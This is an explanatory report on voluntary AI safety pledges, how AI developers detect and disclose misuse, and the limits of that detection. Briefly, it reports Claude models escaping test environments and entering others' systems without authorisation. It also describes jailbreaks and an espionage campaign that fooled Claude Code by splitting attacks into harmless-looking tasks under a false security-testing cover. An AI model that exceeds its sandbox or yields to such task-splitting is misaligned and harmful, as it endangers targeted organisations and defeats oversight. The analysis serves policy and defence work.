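# Voluntary AI governance and misuse: detection, disclosure and predictable model behaviour

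## What voluntary frameworks promise about misuse

Voluntary AI governance is the part of AI policy that relies on companies' own promises. Since 2023 the companies that train the most capable AI models have pledged to test them for dangerous abilities, safeguard them and share some of what they learn. They have made these pledges at the White House, at international summits and in policies on their own websites. No statute required the pledges, and for the most part no court or agency can penalise a company that stops keeping one. Many of the pledges concern misuse, which means people using a model to cause harm.

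In the United States, voluntary promises still serve many of the purposes that law serves for aircraft or medicines. President Donald Trump met technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, after a run of AI security incidents, and the meeting produced another voluntary accord. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation and a stopgap in the absence of federal legislation, which Trump opposes and on which Congress is deadlocked.

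### What counts as misuse

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses an AI model to cause harm. For example, an extortionist who can barely program has a model write code to break into a hospital's network. A fraud ring uses one to write hundreds of messages at a time impersonating a bank. Someone planning to attack a crowd asks about weapons, timings and the guards at the door. In each case the model supplies labour or knowledge for a human's aim. An attempt counts as misuse even if the model refuses, because the person may try again with different wording or a different model.

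Misuse differs from two other kinds of harm. If a model gives a nurse the wrong dose for a patient, that is an accident. Nobody meant any harm, and the remedy is a more accurate model or a more careful hospital. A model can also do harm unprompted, by acting against its instructions or beyond them. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises four such cases reported by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. These cases arose in the company's own testing, with no hostile customer involved, and the remedy is training and containment. Dealing with misuse instead requires some knowledge of who is using the model and what for.

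The text of a request often doesn't show whether it is misuse, because a security consultant testing a client's network may need exactly the same code as an extortionist. Misuse and unpredictable behaviour can also occur together. In a jailbreak, a person uses a prompt to get a model past the refusals its developer trained into it, so the model does not act as its developer expected. If the person's purpose is harmful, the jailbreak belongs under misuse.

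### What makes a framework voluntary

A voluntary framework is a set of safety commitments that a company has no legal duty to make or keep. A company can decline to sign, and one that has signed can rewrite its commitments or quietly stop honouring them. Some frameworks are still much more specific than many statutes, running to dozens of pages with named tests and named officers.

Voluntary frameworks come in two main forms. One is the joint pledge, a short text that several companies sign together, usually with a government as host. The other is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. ("Frontier" refers to the most capable current models.) Companies also publish usage policies, which forbid customers to use a model for fraud, violence and many other purposes. A usage policy binds the customer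 and gives the company grounds to close an account, but the company decides how hard to look for violations.

The law partly covers these promises. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not have may be deceiving its customers, which consumer protection law forbids. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the European Union imposes its own duties on providers of powerful models. A voluntary document can therefore become legally binding for some companies in some places. The question about voluntary frameworks is what they achieve where no such law applies.

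### From the 2023 pledges to company frameworks

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed a list of eight commitments with the Biden White House. The first was internal and external red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its weaknesses, in areas "including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". The companies also promised to "work toward" sharing information with one another and with governments on subjects including "attempts to circumvent safeguards". For each major new model, they promised to publish its capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

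These commitments applied only to models more powerful than those already on the market, so they didn't cover GPT-4, the leading model of the time. The reporting commitments are also narrower than they look. One covered rewards for outsiders who report flaws to the company, and another covered what a company publishes about a model when it releases it. The nearest thing to a promise to tell anyone about actual misuse was the information-sharing clause, in which companies agreed only to "work toward" sharing information. The companies also didn't commit to monitoring how customers used a model once it was on sale.

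In October 2023, the G7 governments issued a voluntary code of conduct that went further on both points, at least in wording. They called on developers to identify and mitigate, where appropriate, "incidents and patterns of misuse" after deployment, and to work towards reporting incidents to one another and to governments.

The next joint pledge came at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Chinese, Korean and Emirati ones, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before deployment, taking into account how well its safeguards worked against "foreseeable use and misuse". Each would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable unless the company could reduce it, and in the extreme case would not develop or deploy the model at all. The companies were to publish frameworks covering these promises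 before the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised monitoring, but only of how close a model came to a threshold. They would be publicly transparent about how they carried out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the benefit. They would give more detail to "trusted actors" such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

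Three companies had already published such frameworks. Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before the summit. All three work in roughly the same way. The company picks a capability that would be dangerous if misused, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and describes the level at which the danger becomes serious. It then tests each new model against that level. If a model reaches it, the company applies stronger safeguards before release or holds the model back.

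Misuse is much more central to the companies' own frameworks than to the joint pledges. Google DeepMind lists capabilities that are dangerous because people could misuse them separately from those that matter if a model itself pursues the wrong aims. OpenAI's April 2025 framework also separates safeguards against malicious users from safeguards against a misaligned model. Anthropic's October 2024 framework required its more dangerous models to have protection that would withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and a way to find and repair breaches quickly. It listed the ability to refer a case to the police "when appropriate" as an example of good practice. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework said the company would "aim" to inform government authorities if a model reached a critical level of capability and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

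Those qualifiers leave the decision to report with the company. The frameworks also set a high threshold for severity, because they address catastrophic risks such as biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. Of the three examples above, only the hacking clearly falls within their scope, and only if it is severe enough. The fraud ring and the man planning an attack with ordinary weapons fall mostly under the usage policy.

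### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The accord of 29 September 2026 is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump, who prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", published it on his social network Truth Social as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It has one page of text and one of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI (some reports list Musk's company as SpaceX). Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in both 2023 and 2024, did not sign this time, although Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos was one of the executives who met Trump that day (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*).

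The fullest account of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the Indian news agency ANI. Each company commits itself to "four layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models (alignment being how far a model's conduct matches its developer's intentions) during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
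2. An internal team with the power to check that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator, which assesses the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and which sees to it that the company fixes what they find.

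The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practice. They acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations", but said they were committed to the steps either way. The signatories of the 2023 pledge meant it to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground.

The accord has stronger checks than its predecessors. It requires every signatory to have an outside auditor review its controls and to answer to a board committee about the results, which neither the 2023 pledge nor the Seoul commitments did. The requirement doesn't settle how much an auditor can establish in practice.

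The text has less on misuse. The risk areas in the layer of internal controls are ones where people could do great harm with a model, so the drafters plainly had misuse in mind, and the phrase "areas like" leaves room for more. But the company undertakes to monitor the model's "capabilities and alignment", with no mention of customers or accounts. The most concrete clause, on hacking in unintended ways, deals with models that exceed their instructions. Mascellino connected it to recent disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI about models that had gone beyond their test environments. One could stretch the clause to cover a criminal who directs a model to break into a bank, since the developer did not intend that use, but it reads more naturally as a promise about the model's own conduct. Zuckerberg's summary to reporters, which Rugaber and colleagues quoted, had the same emphasis, describing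 controls for "detecting if there are any issues with the technology".

Neither webindia123's account of the text nor Mascellino's mentions fraud, ordinary violence, or any duty for the company to tell anyone outside it what it has found. Under the four layers, information about a problem passes from the staff who run the controls to the internal team, an outside auditor hired by the company, and the board committee. The layers do not provide for telling the police, a victim, the public, or a rival developer whose model the same criminal may try next.

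That gap is hard to reconcile with what Trump told reporters that day. He said he expected people to use frontier models for good, but "when they're not, I believe we are going to nab them", according to Duball's report, and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Those agencies would often need to hear from the developer before they could act, and none of the four layers provides for that.

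### Penalties and deadlines

Before the accord was published, House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, as Gold and Talcott (2026) reported in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*. The published text states no consequences for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) noted. The same article reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", which safety advocates do not take to mean enforceable.

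The government has since added some supervision. Trump put four officials in charge of a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Its charter, adopted on 15 October, gave it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, its leaders warned companies at a meeting that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", and one of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Such a system would supply some of the disclosure that the accord lacks, including disclosure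 of jailbreaks, which directly concern misuse. However, no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so for now the warning depends on the companies' possibly strong wish to stay on good terms with the administration rather than on a legal duty.

The accord had no dates in it either. On 3 December 2026 the White House published a set that the task force had agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, laid out:

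| Deadline | What each company is to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Create a team of its own staff to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Make public a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring its own minimum standards for the controls into force |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee, which is to check compliance |

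The deadlines make the pledges easier to check, since by early January anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies to name its auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the steps is also odd, because each company hires its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards that the auditor will presumably judge it against. Each company also writes its own standards, so the six auditors could approve six quite different sets of controls. None of the five deadlines concerns reporting misuse.

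### The argument in four premises

One can doubt that frameworks of this kind are able to manage misuse without supposing that the companies are insincere. The argument goes like this:

1. A company can act only on misuse that it detects.
2. Others (the police, victims, regulators, rival developers) can act only on what the company discloses.
3. Safeguards that a company tests in advance hold only if the model behaves predictably, that is, if it acts in real use as the tests and documentation led people to expect.
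4. A voluntary framework compels none of the three: neither detection, nor disclosure, nor predictable behaviour.

Therefore a voluntary framework manages misuse only as far as companies are able to meet these conditions, and choose to.

The extortionist from earlier shows how the conditions depend on each other. Suppose the developer trained its model to refuse requests for break-in code, and the model refused nearly all of them in testing. If it refuses the extortionist as reliably, the attack stops there. If it doesn't, because he splits the job into innocent-looking pieces that no tester tried, someone has to notice. If the developer notices, it can close his account, but he can open another or move to a competitor's model. Stopping him for good, or warning the hospital, requires someone outside the company to know. So disclosure matters most when detection has worked and the safeguard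 has not, and a weakness in one condition makes the others more important.

Whether companies can detect misuse, and whether models behave in use as they did in testing, are factual, mostly technical questions that logs, experiments and past cases can help answer. The answers may differ between a model that runs on the developer's own servers and an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't see it. A company's good intentions make little difference to the answers, except when they lead it to fund better tools.

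Whether a company discloses misuse it has found depends mainly on its incentives, since telling the police is not technically hard. Disclosure can affect the company's reputation, its customers' privacy, its risk of being sued and its relations with governments. Outsiders also sometimes learn of misuse on their own. A hospital knows when its files are locked, for example, though it may not know that a model wrote the code that locked them.

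The texts above support the claim that voluntary frameworks compel nothing, as far as legal compulsion goes. How much this matters depends on incentives. A company may look hard for misuse because its customers demand it, because its staff would otherwise resign, or because it fears that a scandal would bring on regulation. The lack of compulsion might matter little in such cases, but it matters a lot if the incentives mostly discourage companies from looking.

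A law cannot make a model's behaviour predictable, but it can require tests and inspections and forbid a company to release a model that fails them. Voluntary and mandatory schemes therefore face the same technical limits, and differ in who decides how much testing is enough.

The conclusion also does not imply that voluntary frameworks are useless. Companies may meet all three conditions tolerably well voluntarily, and a law might do no better.

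## How AI companies detect misuse, and what they cannot see

The developer or a cloud partner operates the computers that process requests to ChatGPT or Claude. The developer therefore has a chance to see misuse as it happens, unlike a gun maker or a publisher of chemistry textbooks. But harmful requests arrive among an enormous number of ordinary ones, many of which look like them, and some misuse never passes through the developer's computers.

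### From a flagged request to a banned account

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* web page lists six steps for the team that investigates misuse of Claude: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. Other large developers use similar tools. Google, for instance, limits abuse of its Gemini models by using classifiers, building protections into the models and disabling accounts.

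AI companies usually screen traffic with classifiers first, because no human team could review it all. These are typically small models that read the request, the answer, or both, and estimate how likely the exchange is to fall into a forbidden category. If the estimate exceeds a threshold the developer has set, the system either withholds the answer or lets it through and records a flag. Withholding makes sense when a single answer could do great damage, as with biological weapons. A single fraudulent message or propaganda post matters less, and flagging it is mostly useful as evidence about the account.

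Signals that mean little in one conversation can suggest misuse when combined across one or more accounts. A user may send requests faster than any human could type, or open hundreds of sessions with the same block of instructions. A dozen accounts may share one internet address. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts that drafted emails for a supposed Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote their prompts in the simplified characters used in mainland China rather than the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong, and were mostly active during mainland business hours.

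Some leads come from outside the AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that ran romance, investment and gambling scams. OpenAI began investigating it after a tip from the messaging service WhatsApp. The scammers wrote messages with ChatGPT and sent them over services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, so each company could see only part of the operation.

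Human investigators then read the suspicious conversations, look for related accounts and compare what they find with public material such as social media posts. They also try to establish who is behind the activity. This attribution often depends on someone's carelessness. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), one link to known hackers was an email address used to register a ChatGPT account and, reportedly, to send phishing messages. A worker at a Cambodian scam centre gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. More careful operators presumably appear less often in published cases.

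Finally, the company bans the accounts. A ban is easy to impose, but a determined user can get around it with a new email address and another payment card. The investigation may have a more lasting benefit by improving the automated systems. Anthropic, for example, builds detectors based on the habits of groups it has removed, so that it can spot them sooner if they return.

### Why most alarms are false

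Misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 900 malicious conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

| Conversations | Number | Flagged |
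| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious | 1,000 | 900 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | about 100,000 |
| All | 100,000,000 | about 100,900 |

Only 900 of the 100,900 alarms, under 1%, are real. If the company banned everyone behind a flagged conversation, it would be wrong roughly 110 times for every time it was right. Having staff check each alarm for five minutes would take about 8,400 hours. The company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more malicious conversations.

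Counting flags by account helps a great deal, because malicious users tend to come back. Suppose (still with invented numbers) that the 1,000 malicious conversations come from 50 accounts with 20 each, and the harmless ones from ten million accounts with about ten each. If the developer reviews only accounts with three or more flags, nearly all 50 malicious accounts will be reviewed. If the false alarms fell at random, only about one of the ten million innocent accounts would be.

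False alarms cluster in certain accounts. A security consultant who tests clients' networks may set off the same alarm every working day. If 1,000 of the innocent accounts belong to such people, and all their conversations raise a flag, the developer has about 1,050 accounts to review, fewer than 5% of which are malicious. Someone has to read enough of each account's conversations to tell the consultant from the extortionist. The method also fails against a person who opens a new account for every conversation, unless the developer can work out that the accounts belong together.

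These methods reduce customers' privacy. To count flags over several weeks, the company must keep conversations, or at least records about them, and link them to a customer. To settle the doubtful cases, an employee has to read what the customer wrote, which in the example means reading the work of about a thousand innocent people. People also consult chatbots about more intimate matters, such as illnesses, marriages and legal trouble. Thieves could steal the stored records, and a court could order the company to hand them over.

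Developers have published few error rates for misuse detection. Some of the best known come from Anthropic's classifiers for requests about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues reported that the classifiers cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. In 2026, Anthropic reported that a later version refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Over 100 million ordinary conversations, the first system would produce 380,000 additional refusals, and the later version would refuse 50,000 conversations in total.

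Those figures apply only to blocking single exchanges on one narrow subject. Rates for fraud, propaganda or hacking across whole accounts would be more useful here, but they are much harder to produce because a company can't count the real cases it has missed. It can plant test cases and see how many the system finds, though these cover only the tricks its staff have thought of.

### The cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report

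Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of misuse. It describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and illicit distillation (covertly harvesting a model's answers to train another model). Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and warns that they are not typical. The cases therefore can't show how often detection succeeds, but they give some idea of how operations come to light.

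In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such work can help develop vaccines but can also make a virus more dangerous, and this project was to take place at a military research institute. That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, although the classifier had blocked all the exchanges concerned. Investigators found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The company banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, but the platform's operator was back within days.

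Classifiers had much less evidence to work with in the case of a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 Claude-powered personas talking to at least 25,000 people on a service the studio advertised as fully human. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

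In the third case, a single French-speaking hacktivist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. For a month, the attacker used API keys (the credentials that give a customer's software access to a model) stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the malicious traffic blended in with the customers' own. The attacker got inside at least 14 of 42 targets.

Anthropic is uneven in what it tells about detection and timing:

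| Operation | What first exposed it | Time before the ban, where known |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chikungunya research platform | A classifier blocked a request | Not stated |
| Pro-Russian radio propaganda in the Central African Republic | A tip from the research project All Eyes on Wagner | Not stated |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | A tip from OpenAI | Not stated |
| Attacks on European political parties | Not stated | A month on stolen keys |
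| Data theft by suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group | Not stated | About three weeks on one stolen key |
| Bird flu research from an unsupported country | Not stated | Several weeks and thousands of messages |
| Software for a Russian drone swarm | An internal investigation | At most three and a half months |

The last figure follows from the dates: the drone work began in mid-May, and the report covers bans up to August.

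Whether three weeks is slow depends on how fast the harm happens. In one ShinyHunters intrusion, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, they took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. An alarm after a week would have come too late to stop either intrusion.

Influence operations usually leave more time to act, and an AI developer has an advantage over social media companies because it can see the material while somebody is still writing it. Anthropic removed a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites before the network had built much of an audience, though by then it had published at least 8,913 articles. But propaganda can also have a deadline, such as an election. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, who used Claude to write for Russian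 state media, spread fabricated claims about Moldova's president before the election of 28 September 2025. Anthropic's report covers disruptions from December onwards, so the ban came at least two months after the vote.

Outsiders can check only parts of this, and the company decides what to leave out. News coverage doesn't add much verification. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for example, takes its case details from Anthropic's text. A few cases have independent support. All Eyes on Wagner had reported on the Central African radio station, and in 2023 Forbidden Stories had described a surveillance product that closely matches one Anthropic found a vendor building with Claude.

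### When every step looks harmless

The clearest example of misuse that a filter on single requests could hardly catch is an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and investigators confirmed a handful of break-ins. Humans chose the targets and approved the main decisions, while Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

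The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software also split the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. The sustained nature of the activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second.

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it found them. It hasn't said when the campaign began, only that the deception worked long enough to get it under way, so it's unknown how long the group went unnoticed.

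Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns in a much larger set of cases, the 832 accounts they took from those Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the users' actions to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' techniques. They then gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. They added the three parts rather than multiplying them, so a user who has built working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score instead of zero.

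The number of techniques a user employed was only weakly correlated with their risk (0.27). The median user employed 16. The espionage group, which had the maximum risk score of 100, employed 30, but several low-risk users employed more than that. The group stood out because it had Claude chain the steps together with little human help. The best single marker of high risk was using Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a network after breaking in. Only 54 of the 832 users did this. Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to detect behaviour typical of the highest-risk users.

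The share of users at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the increase. They also selected the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because these had left enough detail to classify, so people whom Anthropic stopped after a request or two are probably under-represented. People whom it never caught are missing. The sample can therefore provide a lot of information about the misusers Anthropic caught, but it can't be used to estimate how many there are in total.

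### Other companies' reports

OpenAI's reports, like Anthropic's, describe each group, its methods and its impact, and are just as difficult to turn into statistics. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of accounts that probably originated in China. One produced posts blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI describes the posts in detail and found that most drew little or no engagement. It does not say how many accounts it banned or how long it took to find them, so readers cannot tell from the report whether OpenAI was quicker than Anthropic.

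Google also has evidence from the victims of attacks. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) draws on activity on Gemini, the company's own research and the work of Mandiant, its incident-response business, which investigates break-ins at other organisations. An investigator examining a break-in may find traces of AI-written code even if the attacker used a competitor's model or one that no company monitors. Microsoft can also study attacks from the victim's side. In July 2026 its threat intelligence team published an analysis of a method for stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic says a Russian espionage group that used Claude employed the same method.

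These two kinds of evidence complement each other. The developer's logs can show how an attacker used the model, but not always whether the attack worked. OpenAI, for instance, could not establish how much the Cambodian network took in total, and relied on the scammers' own messages for the claim that individual victims had lost thousands of dollars. A victim's records show the damage, but may not show which AI model the attacker used.

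### Why ban counts do not measure misuse

OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). That count can rise because misuse has increased, detection has improved, or the company has decided to write up more cases, so it does not measure the amount of misuse or how well the company deals with it. Separating these explanations would require knowing the total amount of misuse, including what nobody found, which no one knows. A hypothetical company that banned 1,000 malicious accounts in a year would have caught 80% of them if there were 1,250 in total, but only 5% if there were 20,000.

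Misuse is also hard to count because one account does not always correspond to one case. Anthropic found that one man in Bangladesh had rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, so his propaganda operation could appear as many bans. It also found an account that was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used it to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses. Of the nine accounts linked to the Russian drone group, eight had done only ordinary freelance work, and whoever compiles the figures decides whether to count that case as one, nine or something in between.

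### Where developers cannot look

The developer of an open-weight model has no traffic to monitor and no accounts to ban, and users can remove any filter supplied with the model. A hosting company that runs the model for customers could monitor them, but someone who wants to avoid this can run it on private hardware.

A consultant used Claude to write the software for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform that Mali's state intelligence service can use to compile a dossier on any phone number. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it.

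OpenAI encountered a similar limit in a case involving Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators then found one of the campaign's hashtags, in small quantities, on several websites. Other reports by this user described experiments with locally run models, including the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) adds that the updates mentioned plans for a large influence operation based partly on such models. OpenAI learned all this because the user asked ChatGPT to edit the reports.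 If the user had edited them with a local model too, the company would have found little beyond the refused request.

Distillation may make this blind spot more serious. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026, and that the results helped train Alibaba's Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation could pass on abilities relevant to biological and cyber attacks even when the harvested exchanges contained little on those subjects, but the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models, so its account of the danger calls for some caution, but the blind spot exists for any ability that ends up in a downloadable model.

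A developer may have only a partial view of how a model is used, even on its own servers. Some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the developer does not store their conversations. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. A classifier can still screen each exchange as it happens, but investigators cannot read past conversations to look for a pattern. The chikungunya platform used a service with zero data retention to hide content. The blocked request would normally have gone through the platform, so Anthropic may have seen it only because somebody sent it another way. After the bans, the platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention.

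Resold and stolen access hides the user's identity but not the content. The developer sees a paying customer, while the user is someone else, often in a country where the service is not available. When keys are stolen, the malicious activity appears under an innocent company's name, and cutting it off also interrupts that company's service. The problem isn't limited to Anthropic. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Google has also found attackers stealing access to paid AI services.

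A user can also spread the work over several providers. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a small model from another company to suggest replies to its human workers, and a third to produce profile pictures. The chikungunya platform sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse. OpenAI had already noted in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding malicious users who appeared to use more than one model. Each provider may then see only a part of the job that looks harmless. It can see the whole only if the others share what they know, as OpenAI did with its tip about Kenya.

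Nobody knows how much misuse falls into each of these gaps, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how the losses accumulate. Suppose 70% of misuse takes place where a developer can see it, and developers detect 60% of that, half of it in time to prevent the harm. They then stop 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21% of all misuse, ignoring attempts that end because the model refuses. If developers detected all visible misuse, but still only half of it in time, they would stop 35%. If the visible share fell to 40% because more people turned to open-weight models, developers would stop 12% at the original detection rates.

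## Who is told when misuse is found, and why companies may stay silent

A developer that finds misuse can close the account and improve its filters without telling anyone. Most other remedies require someone else to act. Only the police can arrest the user, only a targeted hospital can change its passwords, and only a rival developer can close an account the user opens there next. How much a discovery helps therefore depends heavily on whom the company tells and how soon.

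### Five audiences

| Audience | What it can do with the information | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police and intelligence agencies | Identify the user, investigate, make an arrest, prevent an attack | Account details and conversations, quickly |
| Regulators | Compare companies, notice trends, order changes | Figures that every company counts in the same way, including failures |
| Victims | Change passwords, take precautions, seek a court order, sue | The fact that someone is targeting them, and how |
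| Other developers | Look for the same user or method on their own services | Email addresses, payment details, prompts, techniques |
| The public | Recognise a scam, choose a product, press for a law | Totals, error rates and typical cases |

The needs of those who might be told about misuse often conflict. Police usually want a suspect to know nothing until they act, while a person in danger needs a warning at once. A rival developer can use the attacker's email address but does not need the victim's name. A company can therefore inform one of these groups without informing the others.

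The police can also demand records, but only if they suspect that the records exist. Before an attack they usually don't, so they depend on the company to come forward.

Victims are in a weaker position, since they can't search anyone's records and may not know they are victims. An anonymous woman sued OpenAI in California in April 2026 over her ex-boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she alleges that he used it to write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as abusive and dangerous, and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. Her lawyers' *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), an urgent request for a temporary court order, asked OpenAI to cut off his access and tell her if he tried to return. It also asked the company to warn the police and any other potential victims named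 in his chats if it had reason to believe he was a threat to those people. She already knew about the harassment, but other people in his chats may not have known that he had written about them.

In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable care to protect that person. The current lawsuits may settle whether any similar duty applies to a company whose software holds the conversation.

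Telling one victim may also not be enough. In one of the data thefts in Anthropic's September 2026 report, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If Anthropic warns only the provider, the customers depend on the provider to tell them, and it may be reluctant to do so because it could damage its reputation.

Regulators need information from every company, because one company's figures mean little without the others' for comparison. When reporting is voluntary, the first company to report fully may look like the most dangerous one. Requiring every company to report would remove that disadvantage, which may be one reason OpenAI asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory national requirements that include incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

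### Sharing between developers

When one developer refuses a request or bans a user, the user can go elsewhere, as happened with the chikungunya platform. In *Anthropic report*, Basu (2026) took that case as a reminder that a single developer's safety rules have limited effect.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much sharing could help. Suppose a fraudster uses three services, each of which has an independent 60% chance of catching him. Without sharing, he loses all three accounts only if every company catches him, which happens in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%, of cases. If the first company to catch him tells the other two and they act on it, he loses all three accounts whenever at least one company catches him, which happens in 1 − (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.936, or about 94%, of cases. The real gain would be smaller, because someone careful enough to fool one company will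 often fool the others too, and he can open new accounts under a new name.

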